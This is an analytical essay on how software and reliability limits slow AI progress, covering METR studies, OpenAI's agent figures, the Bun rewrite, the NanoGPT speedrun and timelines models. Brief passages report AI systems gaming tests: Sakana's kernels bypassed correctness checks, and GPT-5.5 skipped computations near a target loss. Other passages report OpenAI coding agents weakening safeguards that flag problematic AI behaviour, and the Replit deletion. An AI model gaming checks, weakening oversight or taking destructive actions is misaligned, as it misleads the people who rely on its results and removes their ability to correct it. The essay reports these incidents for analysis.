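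Rabanser and colleagues used one fairly simple scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. They planned to add Claude Code and Codex. The reviewer on PREreview thinks companies make agents dependable mainly through scaffolds, so a study that holds them fixed measures the reliability of models more than that of products. A scaffold that required a person to approve every destructive command could have prevented the Replit deletion, even if the model badly misunderstood its instructions.

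### Signs of catching up or falling behind

The most direct test would be to repeat the Princeton protocol on the models of 2026, with the same tasks and scaffolds, and report pass^5 beside the average so that agents with the same average could be compared fairly. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can range from 33%, if the agent is equally unsure of every task, to 80%, if it always fails the same ones. A new model near the top of that range would be more consistent than an old one near the bottom, and pass^5 would give neither model credit for tasks it failed every time.

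If reliability is falling behind capability, pass^5 will stay low on these tasks while the average score rises, and agents will still be unable to identify their own wrong answers. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons will also keep widening, even after METR has enough long tasks to measure it properly. If reliability is catching up, rewording an instruction should affect results less with each generation of models, including models not trained on such rewordings.

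But benchmarks of this size can't confirm the higher success rates. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent runs without a single failure. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000. Only companies that run agents on real work have that many attempts, and they would have to record every failure, including those that a person fixed without reporting.

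## Whether agents' output becomes finished work

An agent succeeds on a coding benchmark when its code passes a set of tests, but code in a real project is finished only when a person agrees to use it. Agents' code often passes the tests without being accepted.

### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python programs. Four maintainers of three of those programs reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change (accept it into the program) and gave their main reason if they would not. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

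The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so part of any rejection rate reflects differences in taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

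Some rejected changes did not fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains were mostly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models. Poor style is probably easier to correct with better instructions than a fix that doesn't work.

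The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. But the agents benefited because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines.

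Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that a project's own tests can be too strict for a benchmark because they were written to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one.

Time horizons depend heavily on how success is judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR also found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by about ten points a year, but this difference mostly disappeared among models that led the field when they were released.

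### From a slowdown to a speed-up that is hard to measure

Code that passes tests but still needs rework can slow its user down. METR measured how AI affects task time in a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of their speedup.

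The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

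Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but the interval around each includes zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, put the speed-up at 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most.

METR thinks these numbers are too low, because the developers who expected most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Some declined to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

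A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI (the numbers are invented). AI saves 6% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial measures a 6% saving, but the saving across all ten is 28%.

Agents also made it harder to record how long a task takes, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but it depends more on what developers told METR than on the measured times. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

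### What OpenAI counts

AI companies are short of people who can keep clusters running and write fast code, so whether agents can do that work matters more for the software lag than whether they can fix small problems in Python libraries. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. But an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so one agent that runs around the clock accounts for three workdays a day. A company could reach 3.1 with little more than one such agent per employee, even if much of what the agents did was useless.

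OpenAI also uses a model to classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November the company estimated how often agents succeeded without help. According to EconoTimes, that rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The unaided success rates mentioned earlier, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves models, cover August to mid-October.

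Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the last figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks. That is too harsh, because the 25% excludes any task an agent finished after one hint.

To turn a success rate into time saved, one also has to know how long people spend describing the task and checking the result. Suppose the task takes a person T hours by hand, the description and checking take h hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The share of time saved is then

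$$\text{share saved} = p-\frac{h}{T}$$

For a three-hour task with 45 minutes of describing and checking, h/T is 25%. An agent with a 46% success rate would save 21% of the person's time, while one with 23% would waste 2%. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring would save 54%, and its 25% for serving code would save nothing. The 45 minutes is an invented figure, and real savings may be larger because a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind. But the calculation shows how an agent that succeeds fairly often can still slow an expert down, as in METR's first trial, and why doubling the success rate can matter more than it seems to.

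OpenAI's figures don't include this human time or show whether a result went on to improve a model, which is what the company ultimately wants from research. The September success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear, and those may well have gone worse than the rest. The rising rates understate progress if researchers delegated harder work as agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and changed its method for the November comparison.

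An agent that completes a task without help can also make changes nobody wanted. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

The company's researchers find agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, although part of that increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would rather give up 30% of the team's compute, a large share for a company that competes for every chip, or 40% of its staff, than lose the best coding agents. But this is a stated preference, and METR's first trial found that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

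### Bun in 11 days, and the months after

Rewriting a program in another language is among the largest jobs that agents have done almost alone. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) lists the crashes and memory leaks that resulted. Rust's compiler inserts the code that frees memory and rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs.

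Sumner did much of the rewrite with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs its team, so Anthropic and the Bun team both had an interest in a good result. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days in May 2026 and cost $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, not counting the machines that ran the tests.

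Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. If the two give different results for the same input, the agent can detect a problem and try again without asking anyone. Bun's team already had a large set of tests, which it ran on every change with a tool that detects memory errors. It also fed random programs to Bun around the clock to look for crashes. A new feature has no older version to compare with, so someone first has to decide what it should do.

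In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames Bun's problems on poor code quality and says the Zig team had been horrified by the code for years. 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, relays his objection to relying on tests to check the Rust version. Bun's developers consider its million lines safe without human review because the code passes the tests. Kelley asks why, if the tests are that good, they didn't catch the bugs in the Zig version.

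The Rust compiler checks for memory errors that the tests missed, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe. But it can't check whether the translated code does what Bun is supposed to do, so a mistake in the translation can go unnoticed, as the old bugs did, wherever the tests don't cover Bun's behaviour.

Anthropic quickly adopted the new version, and Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

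The stable public release took much longer than the 11-day rewrite. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by Piirainen, a long-time user, collects the team's announcements. In June, Sumner promised the release for 7 July, but on 17 August, 95 days after the rewrite ended, it was still a day away. The rewrite can't be blamed for all of the delay, because the team said the new version also fixed more than 3,000 other issues. Users could already install a preview before the stable release.

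Meanwhile, unfinished changes were piling up. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. In August Piirainen found that the bot had made 15,800 commits (saved changes to the code) in a month, while Sumner had made 790. A project that writes changes faster than it can check them is like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Sumner's team may find a way to automate the checking too, but the number of open proposals doesn't suggest that it had done so by late July.

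### NanoGPT and what $10,000 buys

Training software can be as easy to score as a rewrite. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, 82 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR classified the records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Early contributors mostly borrowed known techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own. According to a rough estimate METR made later, an invented improvement took roughly eight times as much work per 1% of speed gained as a borrowed one. An agent that has read the whole literature can be very good at applying known techniques but of little help once those run out.

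METR compared what agents and people achieve in this contest for the same money. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person improve the result equally. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

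Six models, running as agents, started from a March 2026 record. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then repeated the measurements many times because training times vary by chance.

| Model | Confirmed gain in speed | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

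The two oldest models' apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the programs. The newer models' gains were real but small. METR estimated that a person would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, which METR knows only roughly. If people need $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The starting point also mattered, because agents had already contributed to it and may have made some of the easier gains. METR gave the agents little reason to save money, and a better setup would have lowered their costs but probably wouldn't have raised their best results by much.

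The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' work and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At METR's price for human work, they were worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the model found by timing each step of training. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which helps in this contest but is less useful for other models. Some tricks exploited the rules, such as stopping as soon as the loss happened to touch the target.

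Agents and people also spent their money differently. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. If agents do research mainly by trying things out, a company that replaces researchers with agents will need more chips, and the shortage of engineers will partly become a shortage of compute. A less wasteful setup might change this considerably, and METR didn't test people and agents working together.

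### Kernels that only looked fast

Kernels seem ideal for agents, since a program can check both a kernel's output and its running time. Progress in 2025 was mixed. On KernelBench, a Stanford test of 250 kernel-writing tasks, the best models at first matched or beat the standard PyTorch version on fewer than a fifth. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The kernel must have originally taken up only about 5% of training time.

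In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones, but users who tested them found that one was about three times slower. Sakana AI then explained that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Any search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the highest score will tend to find such flaws, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

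In a milder 2026 example from METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5.5 modified a kernel to skip two large matrix multiplications once the loss neared the target. This made training about 0.5% faster and didn't break the contest's scoring, but the maintainer rejected it as too brittle. A developer who trains a model for months would gain nothing from the trick, because that training doesn't end at a fixed target loss.

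Engineers can catch many false speed-ups by comparing results on fresh inputs, clearing the memory between runs and timing the whole program as well as the kernel. They also have to treat any gain beyond the chip's physical limits as a mistake. A kernel that gives correct answers in the test but slightly wrong ones in a long training run is harder to detect, because finding the errors may take weeks of cluster time.

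### Which engineering still waits for people

Agents have already taken over much of the routine engineering in AI development. They watch training runs, diagnose experiments that won't start, translate code that has good tests, and tune settings against a clear score. In each of these jobs, the agent learns quickly whether it succeeded. This work also addresses causes of the software lag, since a fault that an agent notices at night no longer has to wait until an engineer wakes up.

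Code that serves models seems to be harder, perhaps because it has to be fast and correct with many users at once, which a short test can't show. OpenAI's published rate doesn't explain the difference. Agents are even further from handling planning. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and models failed METR's test of designing new evaluations. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about research that has no fixed score, although its authors call the findings tentative and acknowledge that their known views could influence such a study.

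People also still decide what to accept, and this may be the slowest step to change. More capable agents will write better code and more of it. If each change still takes as long to review, reviewers will soon limit how much work gets finished, unless a company accepts the risk of letting agents approve one another's work.

The missing measurement is how much accepted work a team completes with and without agents. An AI company could collect a few hundred engineering jobs, such as speeding up slow kernels, repairing failing machines and fixing serving bugs, and randomly assign half of them to teams that are not allowed to use agents. It would choose the jobs before anyone knew the assignments, so nobody could hold back the ones that suit AI. For each job, it would record the hours people spent (including writing instructions and reviewing), the cost of tokens and experiments, and whether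 the change was still in use a month later.

The company could then compare how many hours of chip time each group of changes saved on the cluster. The experiment would delay some jobs, which would take weeks instead of days, and OpenAI's survey suggests that the researchers in the group without agents would hate it. But few other experiments would show whether agents are closing the software gap or mostly adding to the work that people have to check.

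## What the lag implies for forecasts of AI progress

A software lag can delay a new capability by a few months, by years or not at all, depending on how the lag changes as compute grows.

### What each kind of lag does to a date

Suppose a developer's peak compute grows fourfold a year. Raising model FLOP utilization (MFU) from 40% to 80% doubles the developer's useful compute, the same gain as six months of hardware purchases. MFU can't double again because it can't exceed 100%, so useful compute then goes back to growing fourfold a year.

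If compute grows by a factor g each year, doubling MFU has the same effect as 12 × ln 2 / ln g months of compute growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though they found little data on models since 2024. They also cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. At these rates, doubling MFU is equivalent to five to seven months of growth. If growth slowed to 25% a year, it would be equivalent to three years, so better engineering matters more in forecasts where compute growth slows.

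Forecasters who extrapolate from released models don't need to subtract a constant loss from the lag. Those models were trained on clusters that already had that loss, so subtracting it again would make the forecast too slow.

Forecasts do need a correction when the loss grows with scale. In Google's simulation of chip failures, 16 times the chips did about seven times the useful work under the conventional design. If losses kept growing in that proportion, fourfold growth in chips, which the table assumes throughout, would give only 2.7-fold growth in useful compute.

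| Kind of lag | Years until a run has 100 times today's useful compute |
|---|---|
| Constant loss, never reduced | 3.3 |
| Constant loss, but MFU doubles along the way | 2.8 |
| Growing loss, conventional design | 4.6 |
| Growing loss, chips in independent groups | 3.5 |
| Two-year stall, then full recovery | 3.3 |

The simulation assumed more failures than real clusters have, so 4.6 years is pessimistic. But the gap widens for larger increases, and for a 10,000-fold increase the conventional design would be 2.6 years late instead of 1.3.

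In the last row, the developer makes no progress for two years while its chips grow 16-fold, then catches up within six months. Useful compute rises 32-fold in those six months and ends up where steady growth would have put it. A forecast extrapolated from the stall would predict growth that is far too slow, and one extrapolated from the recovery would predict growth that is far too fast. If a backlog caused OpenAI's recent loss curve, reading a new trend into it risks the same error.

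### How forecasting models treat compute and labour

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, maintains one of the most detailed forecasting models. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires and when developers will have that much.

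The original version set the requirement from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers). A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

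The same update added one delay to the model. Developers have to train a new AI system before they can benefit from most software improvements, and simulating those training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Thomas Kwa wrote a much simpler alternative, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters instead of 33. Its main equation is

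$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

where S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half of them, human labour goes twice as far. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β makes further improvements harder as software gets better. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute, C × S.

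Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. Raising f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do, from 50% to 73% requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, which would take seven to 20 months at that pace. Doubling model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would bring each stage forward by only about three months, because effective compute is already growing quickly, mostly through better software. Kwa's median forecast was that AI would be able to do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

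The equation has no term for MFU or goodput, but a constant loss of compute wouldn't matter much, since Kwa set the parameters from the pace of progress at companies that already had that loss. Someone who expected the loss to grow would have to enter slower growth for C. The equation also leaves out the time needed to build scaffolds or reorganize a laboratory, because f depends only on effective compute.

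### Ten times the labour with the same chips

If agents supply much more research labour while the number of chips stays the same, the result depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

$$E = \left[\,a L^{\rho} + (1-a)\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

E is research effort, and L and C are labour and research compute, both set to 1 at the start. The share a is how much labour counts at that point, and ρ describes how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function LᵃC¹⁻ᵃ, in which extra labour always helps. When ρ is negative, fixed compute caps effort, and a more negative ρ lowers the cap.

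METR's model uses a Cobb–Douglas production function with a labour share between 0.12 and 0.35. The AI Futures model's median for ρ is −0.15. This table uses a labour share of 0.35 throughout and keeps compute fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.2 | 5.0 | no ceiling |
| −0.15 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 17.7 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
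| Effort equals the scarcer input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ρ at −0.15, for example, ten times the labour gives 0.35 × 10⁻⁰·¹⁵ + 0.65 = 0.898, and raising that to the power −1/0.15 gives 2.1. The first two rows are almost the same at ten times the labour but differ noticeably at 100 times. That supports part of Kwa's defence of Cobb–Douglas, that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. The AI Futures Project avoids Cobb–Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which Kwa doesn't find so implausible.

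The data for estimating ρ are poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of a CES function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the results diverged. A major uncertainty is whether useful experiments must grow along with the main training runs. If so, a fixed stock of research chips supports fewer and fewer experiments.

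Recent evidence casts some doubt on the lowest estimates of labour's share. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpret METR's assessment of Anthropic as meaning that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Cobb–Douglas with fixed compute, that speedup requires 4.6 times as much labour if labour's share is 0.35, but 83 times as much if it is 0.12. Few people would claim an 83-fold increase, so either labour's share is above 0.12 or something else, such as extra research compute, contributed to the speedup. Todd estimated in the spring that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress about 1.2-fold, which corresponds to a share of 0.39.

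### When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Researchers have long used computers to build better computers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers' view that AI tools continue this pattern, much like modern programming languages, which replaced machine code without setting off runaway progress. Observers agree that better AI helps build better AI, but disagree about how much.

Cunningham and colleagues express it as a chain of elasticities, which say by what percentage one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or chips, is

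$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, r, is the growth of compute efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and the third is how much a gain in compute efficiency improves the model.

By their numbers, gaining one point on Epoch AI's capability index takes about 15% more effective compute. They take r to be 1, so 15% more research effort eventually produces 15% more compute efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each improvement leads to another about 60% as large, and the series dies out with a total gain of 2.4 times the original.

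So a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. The threshold also depends on how fast methods have been improving, which is disputed. The next table keeps their assumption that research effort triples every year and varies only the growth of compute efficiency, using estimates they collected.

| Yearly growth in compute efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
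|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

On the last estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. Davidson suspects that rumoured figures of tenfold a year wrongly include some of the benefit of bigger training runs in the gains from methods. A fixed stock of chips would not provide that benefit. Research effort may also have more than tripled in the past year, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

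Agents that fix the software lag are likely to cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Agents do best where results are easy to check, as in making serving code faster, but some of those improvements are tightly limited. A kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Even without such a limit, the gains fade as the steps that agents don't speed up come to make up most of the cost of training. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

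In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists were less sure that bottlenecks would limit an acceleration. They listed several ways it could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Davidson divides the same loop into three stages, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better models. Together, the stages have to explain the recent acceleration. Someone who doubts that agents supplied much labour, as nostalgebraist does, has to conclude that a given effort began to produce more progress, for example because of reinforcement learning. That strengthens the third stage instead of the first, so scepticism about agents doesn't remove the case for a strong loop, although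 a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would have no lasting effect on the loop.

Davidson still thinks compute is most likely to limit progress in the second stage, after labour has increased by more than it has at companies so far. With ρ at −0.15, effort can double twice before the ceiling has much effect. Davidson therefore concludes from METR's report that AI will probably be able to do all AI research much sooner than previously expected, but that it is still an open question whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

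Compute doesn't have to stay fixed for long, since better AI brings in money for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this second feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the outcome as long as automation advances fast enough, but people who expect slow diffusion dispute that it will.

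### Three dates that forecasts often merge

A capability first appears in a laboratory, later becomes reliable and affordable, and then comes into wide use. Compute lost during training affects the first of these dates because it limits how good a model a company can train with its chips. The work on kernels and failures is therefore mostly relevant to that date.

A dependable product must be more reliable than a demonstration, so it can come almost two years later even if progress does not slow. If the 80% and 99% horizons are about five and 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as estimated earlier, and all three double every 89 days, agents that complete a given task half the time today will complete it 80% of the time in seven months and 99% of the time in 22 months.

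Wide use takes even longer, and hardware could limit it as much as people's habits. Todd estimated that all the world's computing power could run the equivalent of only about 100 million workers at GPT-5's level. Better software for running models would therefore help wide use more than a few months of progress would. If it doubled the output of each chip, twice as many people could use the same model immediately.

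The feedback loop depends mostly on the first two dates, and only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it, because companies might keep human researchers for legal reasons or out of inertia.

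Slow adoption could still delay the development of new AI capabilities by leaving laboratories with less money to spend. So far this effect is weak, because most of their funding comes from investors who expect future returns rather than from revenue. It would get much stronger if investors became unwilling to wait for those returns.

### How forecasts of long delays have done

In 2025 the evidence seemed to favour longer timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough that departed from the trend. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, in large part because it expected less help from AI before full automation.

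Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In the project's November update, every author thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. (At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers.) Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report.

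These swings are a reason to be cautious about the new dates too. The same people changed their forecasts by years within months, and the latest change relies heavily on one assessment whose best evidence is secret. They say they rushed out the update because the topic was urgent, and they couldn't determine why their model had been wrong.

The wider forecasting record is also evidence against long delays. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

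| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
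| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Researchers surveyed in December 2024 made their least accurate forecasts about mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

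Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, capability scores had started rising faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged low benchmark scores. On a steady exponential path, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

All this happened while clusters ran at less than half their peak speed and agents were unreliable, so a software lag alone is a poor argument for long timelines. The argument also needs evidence that the lag is growing, or that developers will soon run out of whatever has been making up for it. But not every forecast of fast progress has held up. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their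 scenario, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue by the end of 2026, $225 billion, also looks too high.

People who expect slow diffusion can reasonably reply that nearly all the badly missed questions were about what a model can do in a test, and Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that test scores would rise slowly. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

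The reply does more to defend the slow-diffusion view against Todd's results than to support it. Todd expected fast progress and made the same correct forecast about GDP, so the lack of an effect so far doesn't favor either side. Results on the table's two questions about use, which cover work tasks and revenue, also exceeded expectations. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, and companies can spend heavily on AI before they learn to get much out of it.

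### What to watch

The gain in research productivity per point of capability is probably the most informative number about the feedback loop. If it keeps rising from 9% towards 15%, the economists' condition comes close to being met. If it levels off, that would suggest a spurt. The pace of progress alone can mislead because, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, a loop can pass the self-amplifying threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid in a loop that hasn't passed it. The paper also suggests measuring how long each development cycle takes and how much of an improvement carries over into the next model.

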